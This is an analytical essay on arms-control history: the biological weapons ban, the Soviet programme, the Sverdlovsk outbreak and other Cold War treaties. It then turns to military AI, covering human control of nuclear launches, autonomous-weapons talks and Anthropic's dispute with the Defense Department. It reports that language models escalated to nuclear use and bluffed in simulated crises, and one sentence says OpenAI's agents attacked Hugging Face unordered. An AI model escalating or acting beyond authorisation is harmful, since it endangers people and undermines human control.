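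A breach would at least be unusually easy to detect, because researchers in any country can download the published weights and test them. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) rests its case for a US–Chinese agreement mainly on this point, since neither government would have to trust the other or admit inspectors. The weakness is that publishing the weights does the harm at the same time as it reveals the breach. An inspector who finds a forbidden missile can have it destroyed, but a researcher who finds a forbidden capability in a published model can only warn people. A developer might also give weights privately to a favoured government, or release them and claim they were stolen.

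The United States and China would both gain something if everyone complied with the norm, since neither wants criminals or terrorists to have a dangerous model. A similar shared interest produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American media reported that the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors was on the agenda for Trump and Xi's summit in Beijing. *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (The News International, 2026) reports that in July both countries signed a statement of 21 Asia-Pacific economies backing open-source AI with "strong security assurance". That phrase is vague enough for any government to accept.

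Such a norm would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, though. America's leading companies sell closed models and would lose little, while Chinese companies have won customers around the world by giving theirs away. China would probably want something in return, most obviously easier access to chips. It may become less reluctant as its models improve, because its companies would have more to lose by releasing them and its government would have more reason to worry about who downloads them.

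Moonshot, Baidu and Alibaba developed the four Chinese models above two trillion parameters, and several other developers are close behind. Including the American companies and Mistral, perhaps a dozen companies would have to comply today, which is few enough for a norm to be feasible. The number will grow as training gets cheaper. Many more people can modify a model than can build one, and Hugging Face already lists 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Any of their makers could train a permitted model past the danger level, so developers would have to keep the models they release some distance below it.

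## Which Cold War weapons bans lasted and which were broken

A norm against open release would forbid one kind of act outright. The Cold War powers agreed to several outright bans, some on a whole class of weapon and others on weapons in a particular place, and most of them held. The worst failure was the ban on biological weapons. Nearly every government supported it in public, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it from the day it took effect.

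### Nixon gives up germ weapons

In 1925 governments agreed in Geneva not to use chemical or bacteriological weapons in war. They could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The Soviet Union started a biological weapons programme in 1928, and the United States and Britain started theirs during the Second World War.

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. It would do only defensive research, such as work on vaccines. By the end of 1972, it had destroyed its stocks.

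Nixon renounced biological weapons even though military trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had shown that germs sprayed from an aircraft could infect animals over a very large area. Commanders had little use for such weapons in battle, because infected soldiers can fight on for days before they fall ill and a change of wind can carry the germs to the wrong people. Nuclear weapons also already deterred a biological attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that if anybody used germs against the United States, it would answer with nuclear weapons.

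Biological weapons cost far less than nuclear ones, so officials also worried that if an American programme showed they worked, poorer countries might copy it as a cheap way to threaten the United States. Public opinion mattered too. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas trial, and American forces were drawing much criticism abroad for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Giving up biological weapons was a fairly easy way to respond to some of these concerns.

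Nixon kept chemical weapons, which his generals valued more than biological ones. The secret memorandum that recorded his decision, *United States Policy on Chemical Warfare Program and Bacteriological/Biological Research Program*, gave their purpose as deterring other countries from using chemical weapons and retaliating if they did. Nixon renounced only the first use of chemical weapons, and he exempted tear gas and herbicides.

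### A convention without inspectors

Britain, which had also ended its programme, proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union wanted to deal with chemical and biological weapons together, but accepted a separate biological treaty in 1971, and the two superpowers agreed on the text. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the superpowers removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification.

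Under the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, members promised never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. They may keep dangerous germs and toxins if the types and quantities are justified by peaceful or protective purposes. A flask of anthrax can therefore be legal or illegal depending on its owner's purpose. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, including the Soviet Union, could veto an investigation. The convention had no inspectors or inspection agency when it took effect in March 1975.

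In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022), the political scientist Robert Trager argues that this omission arose because some powerful countries thought they had better weapons than biological ones, and so cared less whether others cheated. This is a fair account of American thinking in 1972, but Soviet leaders took a different view of what biological weapons might become.

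### Why the Soviet Union expanded its programme

At about the time it accepted the British idea, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own germ weapons work. The relevant military files are still secret. The best account of the decision is Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016), which is based largely on interviews with scientists from the programme's civilian side. Those scientists were not cleared to know how the leaders decided, so his explanation is partly inference.

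Yuri Ovchinnikov, a young chemist who advised the Politburo on science, knew that Western laboratories were about to master genetic engineering and that Soviet biology was far behind. He wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said, though the remark may be apocryphal, that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines but everyone would support one new weapon. So he argued that the United States would probably use genetic engineering to make deadlier germs, and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Several former colleagues told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons.

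Ovchinnikov found an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the existing programme since 1954 and needed a reason to keep it. Some officers thought that it had produced little and that the country's growing nuclear arsenal made it unnecessary, much the same reasoning that had persuaded Nixon. Smirnov and Ovchinnikov won the argument by promising weapons that no enemy had prepared for.

Soviet officials also distrusted Nixon's announcement. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research institutes, and complained that his tour was superficial. The KGB told scientists entering the secret programme that the Americans were still developing germ weapons. Leitenberg describes an FBI and US Army operation in which a double agent told the Soviets, after November 1969, that a covert American programme was continuing. The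 White House did not learn of this until 1971, when the operation ended. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former officials that the operation did not affect the Soviet decision. He may be right, but the Central Committee papers he obtained date from 1986 onwards, so they cannot establish what the leaders believed in 1971.

Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make drugs and vaccines but reported to the Ministry of Defence. The whole Soviet programme, including the parts run by the military and the ministries of health and agriculture, had 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of agents within a year if the leadership expected war. Biopreparat's scientists tried to make plague resistant to common antibiotics and to make smallpox deadlier.

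Zilinskas suggests the general staff may have wanted contagious germs to kill Americans who had survived a nuclear war. But Leitenberg found no evidence of a long-range missile armed with germs, and says the spray systems and small bombs the programme built could not have reached the continental United States, apart from Alaska. Europe and China were more likely targets.

### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

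On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people. Staff had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and not replaced it, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. At least 66 people died over the next six weeks. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, the KGB confiscated the hospital records, and foreign investigators could not visit.

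By 1980 American intelligence analysts suspected an airborne leak, partly because satellite images from the previous spring showed roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine its evidence. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) recounts that he was sceptical, and that in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the facts supported the Soviet explanation. The US government had made a leak harder to believe by also accusing Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, which investigators never substantiated.

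Meselson could test the rival explanations only after the Soviet Union collapsed. His team visited the city in 1992 and 1993 and worked from gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with families and a list of the dead compiled for compensation. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) mapped where 66 patients, some of whom had survived, had probably spent their days in the first week of April. Sixty fell within a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Of the nine who neither lived nor worked in that part of the city, five had attended classes for army reservists there, starting on 2 April. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip from early morning until evening that day, but rarely again that month. Sheep died of anthrax in a village 50 kilometres farther along the same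 line.

This is very strong evidence of a leak from the laboratory, but a leak alone did not prove that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. Meselson's team thought that less than a gram of spores could have caused the outbreak, an amount that a laboratory might hold for permitted vaccine work. American weapons experts thought that the release must have involved pounds of anthrax. Under the convention, whether a laboratory's work is allowed depends on its purpose, so an innocent explanation was still possible after dozens of deaths and fifteen years of argument.

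### Defectors and the admission of 1992

The proof came from insiders. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the main institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later defected too, recalled delivering one draft denial to the foreign ministry, where a deputy minister admitted to knowing that none of it was true.

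Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk when the outbreak happened. In February 1992, as president of Russia, he told President Bush privately that the American accusations were correct, and he said so publicly in May. That September Russia agreed to let American and British experts into its military laboratories, but Russian negotiators obstructed the arrangements until the talks ended in 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote twenty years later. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia again claimed that the Soviet work was purely defensive. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* adds that Russia has never properly declared, as the convention requires, that the programme ended.

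### Why moral support was not enough

Few governments defended germ weapons, and the Soviet Union had spent decades falsely accusing the United States of using them. Soviet leaders plainly understood that possessing them would look shameful, so they hid their programme. They kept it more secret than even their nuclear weapons, and foreigners could not see what was growing in Soviet fermenters.

Secrecy also protected the programme from critics at home. In the early 1970s, only a few civilian officials and officers had the special clearance, so most people who might have objected never had the chance. Brezhnev left military decisions largely to the Ministry of Defence, where Smirnov and his officers stood to lose their work if the country kept its promise.

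Inspections might have helped by making cheating riskier and, if they had covered American laboratories too, by making it harder for Smirnov's side to claim that the United States was cheating. They would not have persuaded everybody. Zilinskas thinks the highest intelligence officials probably knew that the American programme had ended and had reasons to let others think otherwise. Governments tried to add inspections to the convention in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American drug companies.

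Still, the ban seems to have limited what the Soviet Union could do with its weapons, because a government cannot deter an enemy with a weapon it denies having. Trager argues that bans matter even when somebody violates them. He notes that only Syria has recently claimed to have biological weapons, and that scientists cannot openly admit to working on them. The number of governments that admit to having such weapons is poor evidence of how many have them, but secrecy does make the work harder for scientists, since a secret programme recruits from a smaller pool and cannot publish. The convention also held the United States to a decision that a later president might have reversed.

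An AI laboratory could hide forbidden work much as Biopreparat did, because that work would use the same staff and machines as permitted work. Outsiders may again have to rely on former staff to reveal it.

### Antarctica, space, the seabed and the weather

Four other Cold War bans have a much better record, mostly because they asked for much less.

Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. They agreed to ban military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent. They also set aside their territorial disputes, which had led Argentine troops to fire over the heads of a British party in 1952. Any of the twelve may inspect any station at any time, an unusual concession for the Soviet Union, which resisted inspections at home. Britain and Argentina kept their 1982 war over the Falkland Islands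 out of the treaty area. But there was little in Antarctica to fight over, and neither superpower had a military reason to base weapons so far from its enemies.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids its members to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or elsewhere in space, and reserves the Moon for peaceful use. It allows spy satellites, conventional weapons in orbit and missiles that pass through space on the way to a target, so the superpowers kept everything they were using. A bomb in orbit costs more than a missile in a silo, is harder to control, and passes over its target only at certain times.

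The Soviet Union soon tested and then deployed a missile that would enter orbit but come down on its target before completing a full circuit. This path would let it approach the United States from the south, where there were fewer radars. McNamara said in 1967 that the missile did not break the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, because it would not complete an orbit and the tests had carried no warheads. The United States lost little by accepting this reading. The ban may now face a harder test. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which would breach the treaty if Russia placed it in orbit. Russia denied developing such a weapon and vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban.

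The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans its members from fixing nuclear weapons to the ocean floor more than twelve nautical miles from their coasts. Hardly any country wanted to do this, since submarines can carry the same missiles and are harder to find because they move. The Soviet Union had first proposed banning all military use of the seabed, but the United States refused because it had laid microphones there to listen for Soviet submarines. The final treaty allowed the microphones.

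The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 bans hostile changes to the environment only if their effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". An accompanying understanding defines "widespread" as several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" as months or about a season. From 1967 to 1972 American aircraft had seeded clouds over South-East Asia to turn North Vietnamese supply routes to mud, with doubtful results. An army could argue that a few weeks of extra rain on one road fell below the convention's limits. The convention does not forbid research, and no government has had a technique powerful enough to make breaking it worthwhile. In 2012 Putin wrote that future weapons would use "geophysical" and "genetic" principles. Leitenberg points out that geophysical weapons would violate the environmental convention and genetic weapons the biological one, though an essay about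 the distant future is not evidence that Russia has built either.

These four treaties dismantled almost no weapons. They prevented some expensive arms races and let each government stop worrying that the other would start one. This was useful, but such treaties cannot show that rivals will give up something they want.

### Chemical weapons

Restraints on chemical weapons were weaker. The superpowers held tens of thousands of tonnes of them, and Iraq used gas extensively against Iran in the 1980s despite having joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned its use in war. The stigma against gas did not protect Iranian soldiers, whose government had no comparable means of retaliating and few allies to object on its behalf.

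Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention through the 1980s and signed it in January 1993. Members must declare and destroy their stocks and production plants, and accept inspectors at military sites and chemical factories. Trager thinks governments insisted on monitoring for chemical weapons but not biological ones because they considered chemical weapons more useful in battle. By July 2023 members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes they had declared. The United States and Russia had owned most of it, so this ban, unlike the seabed treaty, eliminated weapons that armies had bought and trained with.

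Members have broken the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened to bomb it. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some back, and international investigators later found its air force responsible for further attacks with sarin and chlorine. In 2018 a Russian former spy and his daughter were poisoned in England with Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed in secret, and Britain blamed the Russian state. The Islamic State group, which was not a party to the convention, also used chemical weapons in Syria and Iraq.

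Chemical weapons inspectors established within a few years who had attacked whom in Syria, which biological weapons inspectors never had the chance to do in Sverdlovsk. But Russia protected Syria from punishment in the Security Council, and detection did not end the attacks. Inspections reveal breaches, but governments still have to agree to act on them.

### The bans compared

The table sets the six treaties against the four conditions for restraint. The entries for military value and mutual gain are matters of judgement.

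| Ban | Military value at signing | Clear line? | Visible breach? | Does each side gain if all comply? | Who must comply | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Very low | Yes | Yes, through open inspection | Yes, by avoiding a contest for territory | The few states able to operate there | Held |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Low for nuclear weapons in orbit | Mostly | Hard to see before use | Yes, by avoiding a costly race | Two states at first, more now | Held so far |
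| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Very low | Yes | Sometimes | Slightly | Nuclear states with navies | Held |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Low to the United States, potentially high to the Soviet Union | No, it depends on purpose | Rarely | Yes, especially the nuclear powers | Any state with modern biology, and some groups | Broken on a vast scale by the Soviet Union |
| Environmental Modification Convention, 1977 | Very low | No, it depends on the size of the effect | Sometimes | Slightly | Any state with suitable aircraft | Held, but hardly tested |
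| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Moderate | Mostly | Often, with inspectors | Yes, for states with better weapons | Any state with a chemical industry, and some groups | Mostly held, with serious breaches |

A weapon's military value is a better predictor of whether a ban on it lasted than any of the four conditions. The environmental convention has a vague line and no inspectors, but it has held because nobody wants what it forbids. The biological convention has much the same defects, and they caused it to fail once one member thought it could gain a great deal by cheating.

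### Whether early bans hold best

People who want limits on new weapons often argue that governments should agree on them before armed forces come to depend on the technology. Trager makes this case for autonomous weapons, arguing that the time to act may be limited because destroying an existing capability may be much harder than preventing its spread. He does not test this claim against earlier bans.

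The treaties on Antarctica, space and the seabed seem to support him, since no army had yet put the forbidden weapons there, but the weapons would also have been nearly useless in those places, so these cases cannot show whether the early date or the low value made the difference. Early bans on weapons that later became useful are a better test, and they did badly. In 1899, at the same conference that banned gas shells, governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. Several great powers refused to renew the promise in 1907, when aircraft were beginning to look useful, and in the First World War both sides bombed cities from the air. The biological convention also banned genetically engineered weapons before anyone could make them, since it opened for signature a year before scientists first moved genes between bacteria. But the prospect of those weapons made the Soviet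 programme attractive.

Some bans have worked even though they came after the weapons were built. The United States gave up a germ arsenal it had spent a quarter of a century building, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention destroyed stocks that had existed for decades. In both cases, their armed forces had something better to use instead. There are few such cases, and governments tend to negotiate bans on weapons they can do without, but the pattern suggests that having a good substitute matters more than when the ban is adopted.

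One advantage of an early ban is that no organisation yet exists to fight it. No general's career depended on missiles in Antarctica, for example. The old Soviet programme, by contrast, gave Smirnov a staff, a budget and a reason to want new weapons, and its military laboratories later kept operating after a president ordered them to stop.

For AI, this favours acting early on uses that armed forces do not yet rely on, such as letting a machine order a nuclear launch. But a government can change its mind about a weapon's value within a few years, as the Soviet government did around 1970, and AI is changing faster than biology was then. If countries ban a weapon only because they currently think it has little value, they need a way to check one another's compliance before they change their minds.

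## Limits on military uses of AI

Armed forces already depend on AI, so it is too late to ban all military uses before they begin. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations in 2024, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The department was already using image-recognition software by then. An American official told Bloomberg that such software had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024.

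### AI in recent wars

The best-known use of AI in Gaza is disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name before a strike. The Israeli army replied that its software only helped analysts cross-check intelligence, and that people identified the targets.

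In Ukraine, radio jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so both armies have given some drones software that steers them through the last part of an attack. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that such software could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

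The United States and Israel used AI on a larger scale in their 2026 war with Iran. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that their forces used it to track hundreds of thousands of moving parts and sort out targets. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, about one every four minutes. Iran also used AI to track tankers and American helicopters. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the US military confirmed using AI tools and said that humans made the final decisions. This may well be true, but outsiders cannot tell how closely people checked the software's proposals.

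A general taboo on military AI would also cover many uses that nobody finds shameful. More than 90 per cent of military jobs are support roles, such as medicine and logistics, where armed forces use AI much as civilian employers do. Narrower limits are more promising. Governments could keep machines out of nuclear launch decisions, avoid interfering with one another's nuclear command systems, require human judgement in the choice of targets, and decide who controls the most capable models once armed forces use them.

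### The decision to launch nuclear weapons

On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. A program that only applied the warning rules would have passed the alarm on.

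Around that time, Soviet engineers were building Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. People who worked on it later said the designers had considered a fully automatic version but left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

AI Frontiers argues that leaders still won't let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They trust their own judgement too much to do so, and in China the power to launch belongs to one man, the chairman of the Central Military Commission. Nobody has data from a nuclear war to train a system on, and an enemy could try to deceive it with false signals. These reasons would explain why Presidents Biden and Xi agreed so easily in November 2024 on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks.

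Most other promises about AI and nuclear weapons are just as loose. The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, but Russia has not joined them. Section 1638 of the American defence act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop, though a later Congress could repeal it. Perry World House notes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow letting machines make launch decisions but have not formally committed to renouncing the practice.

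Attempts to write human control of nuclear weapons into wider agreements have gone badly. In February 2023 the United States published a set of voluntary good practices, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, that included a sentence on it. The United States dropped that sentence from the final version in November. More than fifty governments have since endorsed the final version.

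Governments have also met at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) since 2023, when the first was held in The Hague. About sixty of them backed a document at the 2024 Seoul summit that mentioned human control of nuclear weapons, but China did not back it. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the closing document, and neither the United States nor China was among them. When the UN General Assembly passed a resolution in 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, the United States and Russia voted against it. The United States thus accepts the principle of human control in its own statements but resists letting other countries define it.

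The definition of human control matters because the US–Chinese statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Software could still detect a supposed attack, estimate how likely it was to be real, and draw up the president's options. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) points out that nuclear powers have not agreed on what human control means and have no way to hold one another to it. He also worries about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine over their own judgement. According to War on the Rocks, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026, during the American campaign against Iran.

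Leaders may also have less time to question a machine's output. AI Frontiers predicts that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, which get close before radar detects them, will cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for the United States, whose satellites would still detect the launch, but officials might not know where the missile was heading until late in its flight.

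Kimball proposes automated "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block AI actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. He also wants military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and independent auditors to check them. Nuclear powers are unlikely to let outsiders inspect their most secret systems, so it would be easier to start with reports on general procedures.

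A promise not to automate nuclear launches could still matter later, even if it requires no sacrifice today. A president who wanted to break it would have to justify doing so, much as Dulles had to argue against the "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons. But a government could change its command software without outsiders noticing, whereas the United States could not have used a nuclear bomb secretly in Dulles's time.

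### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, a study in which language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played 21 two-sided games, totaling 329 turns. On each turn a model assessed its opponent, announced an action, and then separately chose its actual action, so it could bluff. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

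At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. No model gave in to its opponent, though models sometimes reduced their level of violence. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats more often provoked counter-escalation than compliance. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. Payne concluded that the nuclear taboo did not restrain the models.

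A nuclear strike occurred in 95 per cent of games. AI Frontiers summarises this as models reaching for the nuclear trigger 95 per cent of the time, which could be misread as 95 per cent of decisions. Games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, so if the chance of a first nuclear strike were the same on every turn, 17 per cent per turn would produce a strike in 95 per cent of games (0.83<sup>16</sup> is about 0.05). That is still an alarming rate for a leader or an adviser.

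Payne did not have people play the same game, so he could not show that people would have been more careful. Many ordinary Americans also approved of nuclear strikes when Sagan and Valentino asked them about a hypothetical war with Iran.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared 214 national security experts, who played a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, with language models simulating the same teams. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but they differed significantly on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The results also depended on which model the researchers used and whether it first simulated a discussion among the players. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the simulated teams' actions. Those models are now old, but the study is a warning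 against treating a model's simulated committee as a substitute for a real one.

AI Frontiers objects that such studies reveal little about real command systems because they assume that a leader has handed the decision to a language model or would follow its advice against his own judgement. Armed forces also have little need for AI in nuclear targeting, because nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

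This is convincing about machines that launch weapons by themselves, although China's most secret projects are unlikely to appear in a published list of requests. It is less convincing about AI that gives advice. Kimball says that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are racing to bring AI tools into nuclear command so that they can process more information faster. A staff officer might also ask a general-purpose model for options in a conventional war, and its answer could affect how close the war came to nuclear use. The simulations are a good reason to test any model before it advises commanders in a crisis, but we cannot use them to estimate how likely a nuclear war is.

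### Attacks on nuclear command systems

Governments have made almost no agreements about attacks on the radars, satellites, headquarters and communications they need to control their nuclear weapons. An attacker may hit this equipment without aiming at nuclear forces, since conventional forces often use it too. But a government that loses its warning systems cannot tell whether a nuclear strike is coming, and may be tempted to use its nuclear weapons while it can still give orders.

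Recent wars have come close to this. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian radar station that watches for incoming missiles. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than a hundred drones into Russia and attacked bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Its security service said some drones had used AI to continue after losing their signal. Kimball writes that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons in its 2025 war with Pakistan. India denied hitting a suspected nuclear storage site, though it struck an air base near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's arsenal.

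None of these attacks led to nuclear use, but that is weak evidence that such attacks are safe, because Russia and Pakistan never came close to losing control of their weapons.

For now, governments rely mainly on threats. Russia's published doctrine lists attacks that would disrupt its nuclear response among the possible grounds for using nuclear weapons, and the United States made a similar threat in 2018. These threats may deter deliberate attacks, but they don't prevent accidental ones. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July without anyone at the company ordering it, and an agent built for military cyber operations could reach the wrong network in the same way.

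The Cold War offers only partial models for limiting military uses of AI. In 1971 the superpowers agreed to notify each other immediately if they detected signs of interference with their warning systems, but they did not ban interference. Later treaties protected the satellites each side used to check compliance, but the last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, but that agreement mainly protects civilian plants such as reactors rather than military headquarters.

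A ban on disabling nuclear command systems would benefit any two countries that fear an accidental nuclear war. But neither would want to give up spying on the other, and an intruder who can read a network can often damage it too. A government that discovered an intruder would have to guess whether the purpose was spying or sabotage.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) adds that not all such weapons rely on AI. Since around 1980, for example, warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically.

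Putting a person in charge of a weapon does not guarantee human judgement. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American crew operating a Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British aircraft and killed both airmen. The system had misidentified the aircraft as a missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The US Defense Department set its own rule on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Designers must ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before they are fielded. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target, and the department can change it without congressional approval.

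Governments have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its seventh review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. About 100 governments wanted to start work on binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could block the proposal. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections had earlier forced some formal sessions to be cancelled.

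The conference settled for a compromise that gives an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The group had already agreed on possible elements. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity. In October, 163 states had backed a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. The gap between that vote and the Geneva result suggests how much a few military powers can hold back regulation.

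The ICRC wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people, ban those whose effects nobody can predict, and restrict the rest. The first ban is the clearest because soldiers and engineers can usually tell whether a weapon is meant to attack people or missiles, whereas unpredictability is a matter of degree.

Some observers and former military officials want governments to prepare for negotiations outside the convention, where no single state could block them. Campaigners and sympathetic governments produced the bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 this way, without the United States, Russia or China. Those treaties stigmatised the weapons even among some governments that did not sign. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. Russia's neighbours would probably face the same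 pressure under a treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia refused to join.

Ukraine was among the countries that supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). It has more reason than almost any other country to value drones that can finish an attack on their own, so its position suggests that a government can want such drones and still accept some rules for them.

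### Anthropic and the Defense Department

No international agreement limits what armed forces may do with the most capable general-purpose models. Apart from the law, the main limits have been the terms on which AI companies supply these models. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government went to court after a dispute over such terms.

The department had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two bans, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

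Amodei's objection to autonomous warfare was mainly practical. He told the department that Claude could not yet do it reliably, and that mistakes might have grave consequences. Anthropic also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. At a meeting on 24 February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called these concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

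Anthropic refused. In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company and accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, one of his under-secretaries, later said that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception. Yet on 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". By April, according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

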